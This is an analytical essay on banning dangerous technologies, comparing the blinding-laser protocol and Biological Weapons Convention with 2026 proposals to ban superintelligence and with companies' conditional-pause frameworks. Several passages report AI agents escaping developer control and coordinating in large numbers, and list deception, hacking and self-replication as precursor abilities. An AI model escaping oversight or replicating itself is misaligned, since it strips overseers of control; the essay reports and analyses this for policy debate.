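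That spring Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber" in the Philippines and advertised its ability to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), it could injure the naked eye from two to three kilometres away. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. The Army described it as a weapon against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign because officials could no longer assume that blinding lasers were far off.

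In May Human Rights Watch publicised ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, to support a ban. On 31 August the Army signed a contract for fifty of the rifle lasers. The next day Perry renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently and backed the negotiations. Human Rights Watch complained that he had apparently worded his statement to protect every existing American programme. But on 5 October the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop work on the rifle laser and announced the cancellation a week later, the day before the conference adopted the protocol.

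The ban took effect on 30 July 1998. In a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC said this was the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before anyone used it in battle. China joined the ban in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009.

### Compliance since 1995

Twenty years after the conference, the law professor Rebecca Crootof wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that no member had ever violated the protocol and no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. Since then the most serious allegations have come from eastern Ukraine. By May 2018 Ukrainian officials were reporting that lasers used by Russian-backed forces had seriously damaged the eyes of at least six servicemen. At least five of the soldiers injured in such attacks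 recovered almost all their sight. UNIAN's *Russian occupation forces in Donbas employ lasers to blind Ukrainian border guards* described another case, in which a guard looking through an optical device saw a yellow flash, felt a sharp pain and lost 80 per cent of the sight in his right eye.

Even if that account is accurate, it does not establish a breach. The guard was using an optical device and lost sight in one eye, and each of those facts puts his injury outside the protocol's definitions. The injury could still be evidence that somebody had used a banned weapon. But *Russia Reportedly Tests Prohibited Blinding Laser Weaponry in Donbas*, from the Pentagon information centre DSIAC, notes that an ordinary rangefinder can be safe for the naked eye and dangerous to someone using binoculars. The legal question is what the laser's designers intended, and investigators would need the laser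 or its design documents to answer it.

Most other incidents involve dazzling, which temporarily overwhelms a person's sight. The protocol permits dazzlers, and US forces used them in Iraq. In 2018 the Pentagon said a military-grade laser had caused minor injuries to two American pilots operating from Djibouti, and in 2022 Australia accused a Chinese warship of shining a laser at a patrol aircraft (The War Zone, *German surveillance plane targeted by Chinese warship's laser in Red Sea*). Germany made a similar accusation in July 2025, which China denied (Burke, 2025, *Germany says China laser targeted aircraft during EU mission*). SpaceWar noted that the laser might have been a guidance system. In November 2025 the crew of the Russian ship Yantar aimed lasers at British pilots who were tracking it, according to the Royal Navy (2025).

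None of these governments reported permanent blindness. However, Doswald-Beck pointed out that any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one. A state can therefore own a weapon that can blind people, call it a dazzler and remain within the rules.

### Four explanations for the laser ban's success

The best-supported explanation is that these lasers had low military value. Human Rights Watch reported an estimate that the United States had spent more than $400 million on them without fully fielding one. Gunners could not easily tell whether they had hit anything, and long-range guided weapons did most of the same jobs better. Perry found little enthusiasm for the lasers among senior officers. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, but it relied partly on interviews with people in the laser programmes.

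There is also evidence that armies found laser weapons somewhat useful, though not indispensable. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 rifle lasers in a $275 million programme, and the Marine Corps ranked a laser fourteenth among 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* quotes a CIA prediction, made "with high confidence", that Moscow would field dedicated blinding lasers.

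At the same conference, campaigners against landmines had real victims to point to and far more public attention, but armies already relied on mines, and the talks broke down. Supporters negotiated a full ban on antipersonnel mines outside the CCW in 1997, without Russia or China (Rosert and Sauer, 2020, *How (not) to stop the killer robots*). A weapon's military value can also rise after a ban. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, at a time when balloonists could barely aim. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewing the ban.

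Substitutes made blinding lasers easier to give up. Crootof notes that dazzlers can often achieve the same military objective. Armies also kept their rangefinders, target markers and any laser meant to kill, a result she calls "morally bizarre". Having substitutes explains the negotiations well, since the United States dropped its opposition once the wording protected its other lasers.

Stigma alone is a less convincing explanation. The moral case against blinding barely changed between 1986 and 1995, yet most governments ignored it until they saw actual products. Stigma probably did contribute to the cancellation of the rifle laser, which the protocol would arguably have allowed as a weapon against optics. Rosert and Sauer stress that campaigners could describe a single injury that everyone already feared. By contrast, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms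 Control* that fear of enemy reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war.

The fourth explanation, which Crootof favours along with the others, is that the ban had a narrow and clear object. This helped states agree. It also makes the compliance record look better, because a rule that leaves out production, magnifying optics and temporary dazzling gives states little to violate. But the line between banned and permitted lasers is much clearer to a weapon's designer than to outside observers.

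All four conditions were present in 1995, so the laser case does not show how much each one mattered. The biological weapons treaty is more informative because a major power broke it even though the weapons were stigmatized and, at least in American eyes, had little military value.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which counts 187 member states. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of biological weapons in war, so the new treaty focused on developing, producing and stockpiling them. The laser protocol, by contrast, bans use and transfer but not production.

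Members may keep germs and toxins for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, in quantities that those purposes justify. The same tank of bacteria can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intent. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any action there. The negotiators accepted a treaty without inspections partly because Moscow resisted inspectors on its territory. Washington also thought it had little to lose, since President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, when the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes biological and chemical weapons as unreliable and hard to control, which made restraint easier.

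Soviet leaders judged their value differently. Soon after signing, they created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that worked on weapons. At its height in the 1980s, the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for military use. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but some eminent Western scientists found the official story plausible, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could prove which account was right.

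The first detailed account came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. British and American officials then pressed Moscow to let them see some of the sites. Their hosts were evasive when they visited in January 1991, but the officials left convinced that the programme was offensive. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, ordered an end to the work and admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the region's Communist Party chief. Russia agreed to further visits that September, but these stopped within a few years, and the Russian military never opened its own biological laboratories. The US State Department still accuses Russia of maintaining an offensive programme.

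From 1995 members negotiated a verification protocol under which states would declare relevant facilities, receive visits and submit to investigations when others suspected a breach. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets, and the talks collapsed. Members are still supposed to file annual information reports, introduced in 1987, but many do not.

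The American objection had some force, because a laboratory can destroy a culture before visitors arrive and grow a new one soon after. But the 1991 visits are evidence that inspection can still be useful. Although their hosts tried to mislead them, the visitors learned more in a few days than outsiders had learned about Sverdlovsk in twelve years.

Scharre and Lamberth count the biological weapons ban among the most successful arms control agreements, despite its exceptions and violators. That is defensible if the measure is how many states build such weapons, but the Soviet programme would count as a failure for a treaty meant to stop every capable state.

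### What a ban needs when nobody inspects

Without inspectors, a ban on conduct that others will notice is much easier to keep than a ban on making something in private. Someone blinded by a laser on a battlefield can go to a doctor and tell a journalist. Soviet scientists made anthrax in secret, and outsiders learned of it only through an accident and a defector. Training a frontier AI model is also easy to hide. A data centre is easier to find than a laboratory, but nobody can tell by looking at the building whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers.

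Complying states must also be able to survive another state's cheating. The Soviet programme was a grave breach, but it did not overturn the balance of power, because the United States and its allies had nuclear weapons. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, a secret lead of several months could keep growing, and the states that had stopped might be unable to catch up by the time they found out.

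Low value is the condition AI most obviously lacks. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that ending the military competition would not be enough, because economic competition would drive AI development on its own. Substitutes are more promising, since a ban on superintelligence would leave companies free to sell ordinary AI, much as the laser protocol let armies keep their laser rangefinders. Those products might satisfy most customers, but they would not reassure a government that feared a rival was building something much stronger.

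A ban also needs a limit that outsiders can check. The Army called its rifle laser a weapon against optics, although it could blind people. A company accused of building superintelligence could likewise say, and might well believe, that it was building a better programming assistant. A compute threshold is rough, but it avoids arguments about purpose.

In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the laser ban as a model for banning one use of AI, weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Crootof compared these weapons with twelve traits of successful bans and found that only one, an active campaign, clearly favoured success. Rosert and Sauer argued that autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and that produces no characteristic injury. Events have so far supported the sceptics. At the CCW's review conference in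 November 2026, members agreed only to go on negotiating, and it was uncertain whether the result would be legally binding, according to Anadolu's *Israel's use of white phosphorus in Gaza, Lebanon violates international law*.

Frontier AI has the advantage that a handful of companies in two countries do most of the work, and Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control becomes more feasible when fewer countries need to agree. Many of those companies' employees are also worried about where the technology is heading, as the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* showed. Some of them might expose a secret project, as Pasechnik did. But he defected fourteen years after the treaty took effect, and a warning about a forbidden AI model would have to come within months.

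## Proposals to ban superintelligence

Proposals to ban superintelligence have to describe something that nobody has built, whereas a Chinese company was already advertising a blinding laser when delegates banned such weapons in 1995. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

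The signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both a broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the summary of Senator Sanders's March bill. The statement doesn't name anyone to decide when these conditions had been met. More than 30,000 people signed within days, including the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay opposing the ban. A short statement is easy to sign because it leaves the difficult drafting to legislators, who began that work in 2026.

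### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote a bill for Britain with the help of the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". His earlier plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), was to prevent superintelligence for twenty years while countries built the institutions to handle it. The bill's main offences would instead last until Parliament repealed them.

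The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September. ControlAI's own draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Sobel's version, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, uses almost the same words. He had previously supported the looser definition in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which covered AI that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

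The draft makes it a crime to intentionally develop superintelligence, to recklessly risk developing it, or to deploy or operate it. The maximum penalty for an individual is life imprisonment. A company could pay £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each further day of the offence. After a conviction, the court would confiscate the model, its training data and the hardware, and would normally have to order their destruction.

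The bill has little chance of becoming law, because bills from individual MPs rarely pass without the government's help. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government was considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to use a separate Commons debate on 26 October to call for restrictions on advanced AI and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

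### The American bill

Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, is broader than the bill text. It describes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This wording could decide whether the ban applies to products already on sale. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,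 said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. If he was right, Astra would be illegal under the summary's wording, but lawyers could dispute whether the bill text covers it.

The bill sets a maximum prison sentence of twenty years, which its sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody had built.

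The bill's pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations and last until the department was fully staffed and had set its rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

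Accounts differ on whether the bill bans systems that show warning signs of superintelligence. Roll Call described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Stan described self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A ban on models that can deceive people would cover much of today's AI, because any fluent language model can write a convincing lie.

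### The California lawsuit

On 12 November, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a halt to further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

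The main law of this kind, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop one. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations by accepting that resources spent fighting the practice could count as such a loss. One test California courts use for unfairness weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, so the companies will probably argue that their models are very useful.

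The plaintiffs have one advantage over the legislators: they do not have to define superintelligence, because their complaint is about what the companies do now. However, a judge who granted the halt would have to specify which training runs it covered. The judge would also decide when work could resume, since a court order of this kind lasts until a court changes or lifts it. In early December, three weeks after it was filed, the case was still at its opening stage.

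### Result, precursor or input

Defining superintelligence by its results captures what people fear, but there is no agreed test for it. Under the 2025 statement, AI must surpass all humans, so it would have to beat the best specialist in every field. The American bill refers to human performance, which could mean that of an average adult. There is also no accepted list of domains, so it is hard to determine what counts as "most" of them. The British definition avoids these comparisons because it depends on whether AI could defeat the state, but no laboratory can safely test that.

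The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would restrict training itself because testing for superintelligence comes late, after a system has been trained. Even then, developers can be slow to notice trouble. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' escape in July, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

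ControlAI proposes prosecuting people for work that leads towards superintelligence. Its draft lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. The AI must be able to do these things independently, but it still qualifies if humans have only token involvement. If someone's work materially improved one of these skills, a court would presume that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would not have to show that a superintelligence existed, but they would still have to show that the person disregarded the risk when a reasonable person would not have.

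The draft would also criminalize useful work. A company that trains AI to find security holes so that its customers can repair them also makes the AI better at breaking into systems. Under the draft, deliberately and materially improving that ability counts as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The company could not defend itself by showing that it had good intentions.

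The draft also makes it an offence to automate AI research, with the same penalties. The offence applies when AI materially influences the goals or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. This would cover recursive self-improvement, but it could also cover a program that designs AI chips. The offence looks easy to evade because the clause on research, unlike the clause on skills, has no wording that disregards token human involvement. An employee who approved each stage without reading it might keep the company within the law.

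Campaigners have increasingly focused on precursors to superintelligence. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on superintelligence, and in September 2026 it asked every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". According to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), it also wanted licences, criminal liability for executives and the exclusion of companies that could not meet basic safety requirements.

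A definition based on inputs such as compute is the easiest to apply, because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it and a cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents. The British draft uses compute only for surveillance, and would require large providers to record who is using their chips, how many and, as far as they know, for what. The American bill uses compute to decide what must stop. Sanders's March bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), focused on data centres, which are even easier to identify but also house much ordinary computing.

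A threshold of 10²⁵ operations is too low now and likely to become too high later. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about twice that amount to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the threshold would stop work on models that nobody regards as superintelligent. It is likely to become too high because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that this requirement halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years, and a developer could then reach it while staying just below the threshold.

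The table applies one definition of each kind to five systems. The last three are hypothetical.

| System | Beats humans in most domains (US ban) | Automates AI research (UK draft) | Trained on 10²⁵ or more operations (US pause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | No | Yes |
| A program that designs AI chips without human approval at each stage | No | Probably | Usually not |
| A superintelligence that human researchers build with a huge training run | Yes, if a test exists | No | Yes |
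| A small superintelligence trained to imitate a larger one | Yes, if a test exists | Only if AI did the research | Not if the run stays below the line |
| Thousands of copies of a permitted model that together outperform any human team | Only if the team counts as one system | Only if they do AI research | No, because nobody trains a new model |

The fifth case is the most awkward, because it could arise without anyone crossing a threshold in training. OpenAI's agents had already coordinated in large numbers in July, but they were far from outperforming every human team.

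Supporters of a ban sometimes answer that Britain has regulated research before it was possible. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), a peer recalled Baroness Warnock's committee, which proposed in the 1980s that scientists should not keep human embryos alive for research beyond 14 days. At the time, the peer said, scientists could manage only two days. In 2016, two research teams kept embryos alive for almost two weeks and then stopped because of the rule.

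This is good evidence that an early limit can hold, but Warnock's committee had a much easier quantity to measure. Scientists can count days, and an embryo's age is a reliable guide to its development. Compute is almost as easy to count, but it is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. A better precedent would need a test of what models can do. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that, according to its text on congress.wiki, would create a programme intended to base regulatory decisions on empirical testing. The bill bans nothing, but it could produce evidence that a ban would need.

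### Bans on specific uses in Europe

The European Union already bans some uses of AI, and these bans are much easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence would be because they concern what people do with a system. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited, among other things, scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' or pupils' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

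The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn pictures of real people into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. An investigator can test an app by uploading a photograph, and a victim can show the image to the police. Some cases will still be difficult, such as a general image generator that a determined user tricks into producing nudes, but the forbidden result is easy to recognize.

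The AI Act does not ban any level of ability. It uses the same threshold as the American bill, 10²⁵ operations, to identify the most powerful general models, which it presumes pose a systemic risk. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, though they may argue that the presumption is wrong in their case. A badly placed threshold therefore means extra work and expense for a European developer, whereas the American bill would stop the project.

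### Support and objections

Surveys suggest that Americans support the general idea of restricting superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults at about the time of its 2025 statement. In that poll, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never exist, and only 5 per cent wanted fast development with little regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), based on an independent AP-NORC poll, reports that 64 per cent held the view in its title. However, agreeing that AI is developing too fast does not imply support for penalties such as twenty-year prison sentences.

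The American bill also has supporters inside the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong, Cappelletti reported. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed a ban in a personal capacity.

**Lost benefits.** Superintelligence might cure diseases that ordinary AI cannot, and Mindplex's essay calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. Supporters reply that they would leave useful AI alone. Casar said his bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. This reply is fair for a narrow ban on superintelligence. It is weaker for the accompanying pause, because scientists increasingly use general models trained with far more than 10²⁵ operations, and the pause would delay the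 successors to those models.

The British draft would let a minister add precursor skills and kinds of forbidden research to the list, and anyone working in those fields could then face life imprisonment. As a safeguard, Parliament would have to approve the additions. Before ordering developers to take precautions, the minister would also have to explain to Parliament why the precautions went no further than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months. The offences also bind the Crown, so the ban would apply to the British government itself.

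In the United States, the argument is about the new department. In early September, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar replied that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for having a regulator, but it does not justify stopping all advanced development until the regulator has filled its posts.

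**Rivals who do not sign.** Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also said he would call AI "superintelligence" from then on because "artificial" made it sound fake. Using the word for all AI could complicate efforts to define it in law.

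Supporters reply that nobody can win this race. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, and proposed that Britain ban it at home and then form a coalition. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that Britain should use its 2027 G20 chairmanship for this purpose. There is some agreement to build on, since 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared in September that AI must stay under human control.

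The commentary's argument depends on leaders believing that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but Trump talks as though whoever wins the race to build it could use it. A government has a reason to race if it thinks it has a fair chance of keeping control, or if it suspects that its rival thinks the same of itself.

A national ban would have different effects in Britain and the United States. Britain has one leading developer, Google DeepMind, whose American parent could move the forbidden work abroad. The American bill would bind most of the leading companies, but Chinese developers could continue. If Finke's figure for their lag is right, the United States would have about seven months to reach an agreement before it lost its lead.

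## Conditional pauses: stopping when a model crosses a capability threshold

A conditional pause avoids the hardest part of drafting a ban on superintelligence, which is defining superintelligence. The drafters name a dangerous ability, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon, and list the safeguards that a model with this ability needs. Developers test each new model for the ability. If a model has it before its developer has the safeguards, the developer stops work until they are in place.

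The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published shortly before the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, lists conditional pauses among promising practices. Companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause development or release if the safeguards were missing.

In the 2023 pause debate, supporters argued that a conditional pause had advantages over an immediate halt to training models stronger than GPT-4. In one of their examples, a developer would have to stop when its model could do 80 per cent of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers and keep running, with 80 per cent reliability. The developer could resume only after showing that the danger would not arise. Because a conditional pause would start later, safety researchers would spend it working with stronger models. The evidence of danger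 should also be clearer by then, so governments might agree to a longer pause. Nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing, because the rule would apply to models that do not exist yet.

The same people accepted that a conditional pause is harder to explain than a simple one, is easier to game, and might come too late. To reduce the risk of pausing too late, they suggested a low trigger, such as a model passing ten tasks from a standard set. They proposed regulations with fairly standardised tests, but companies adopted conditional pauses voluntarily, so each company wrote its own tests and could change them.

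At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Their policies were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Just before that summit, OpenAI reaffirmed the promise in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) and pointed to the framework it had published in December 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed conditions for halting development among their shared features.

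### How low the trigger has to be

Suppose a laboratory could measure a dangerous ability on a numerical scale, and a model became dangerous at 100. The ability grows by 10 per cent a month, and the laboratory tests its models every three months. The worst case is a model that scores just below the trigger on the day of the test, because work on it then continues for another three months. By the next test its ability has grown by a factor of 1.1³, or 1.331. To keep it from passing 100 in that time, the trigger T must satisfy

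T × 1.331 ≤ 100, so T ≤ 75.1.

Tests can also understate what a model can do, because the testers may not have found the best instructions or tools for it. If they miss a tenth of its ability, a model whose real level is 75.1 will score only 67.6, so the trigger for a pause has to be near 68.

| Time between tests | Trigger if tests are accurate | Trigger if tests miss a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90.9 | 81.8 |
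| 3 months | 75.1 | 67.6 |
| 6 months | 56.4 | 50.8 |

A low trigger delays the developer. If the developer stops at 68 and its tests turn out to have missed nothing, it will have stopped about four months before the model became dangerous. Testing more often permits a higher trigger, which recovers some of that time, but this assumes steady growth. If a new training method raised ability by half between two tests, a model at 74 would reach 111 before the next test. With monthly tests and a trigger at 90.9, a model at 90 would reach 135, so the higher trigger leaves less room for a jump.

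Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a margin of this kind. It required the company to test its models at least every three months and keep a sixfold buffer between the tested models and the threshold, measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often at the expense of testing well, and that the science was not mature enough to determine the size of the buffer.

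Both reasons are plausible. In the example, though, testing every six months instead of every three while leaving the trigger at 75 would let a model reach 133 between tests. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how its models would improve, and outsiders would find it much harder to judge whether these leave enough room.

### What the companies promise now

Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026. The second edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. The table uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

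| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon; help with new types; AI in a position to commit serious sabotage; automation of AI research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, and AI research |
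| What crossing one stops | Nothing automatically; Anthropic promises to delay training and release in two situations | High stops release until safeguards are adequate; Critical also restricts development | Release, until the company accepts a safety case; for AI research, also large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
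| If rivals go ahead | The main promise to delay lapses once Anthropic loses its lead | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards but must stay more protective than the rival | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules |

As written, OpenAI's text is the strictest of the three. It requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it. Its main weakness is a clause, added in 2025, that allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI undertakes to remain more protective than that competitor, but this requires little if the competitor has hardly any safeguards.

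Google DeepMind's first version, in 2024, was closer to a conditional pause. The company said then that it would pause release or development, or take other precautions such as more precise tests, if a model neared a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic lists what it will do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For new types of biological weapon, it recommends that every developer be able to withstand even well-resourced attackers, while it commits to keeping its own protections at least as strong as they are now and extending them to more uses. Neither list requires Anthropic to stop training when a model crosses the threshold.

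Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, and only in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic would delay until it matched them. Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is close behind, although Anthropic says it is preparing for that situation. It says it would still strongly consider a pause in that case.

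A model counts as highly capable when it crosses the threshold for AI research. It does so if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective compute, doubling would require something like an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count a steady or slowing pace, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. AI could therefore do most of the research without crossing the threshold if other sources of progress were shrinking.

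Amodei's September account of recursive self-improvement comes close to this definition, though the "drastically" faster progress he described may not amount to a doubling. The policy leaves the judgement to Amodei himself and the responsible scaling officer.

Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer chooses its thresholds and can revise them if it publishes the revision with its reasons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules.

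### Anthropic's promise to stop alone

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the framework as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean Anthropic would stop even if nobody else did.

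The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help to prevent it. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, while it made the case for regulation to the US government.

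In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the commitment to stop. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It kept its existing safeguards and promised public reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. In April it added that it might also consider pausing in situations the policy did not cover, but pausing remained optional.

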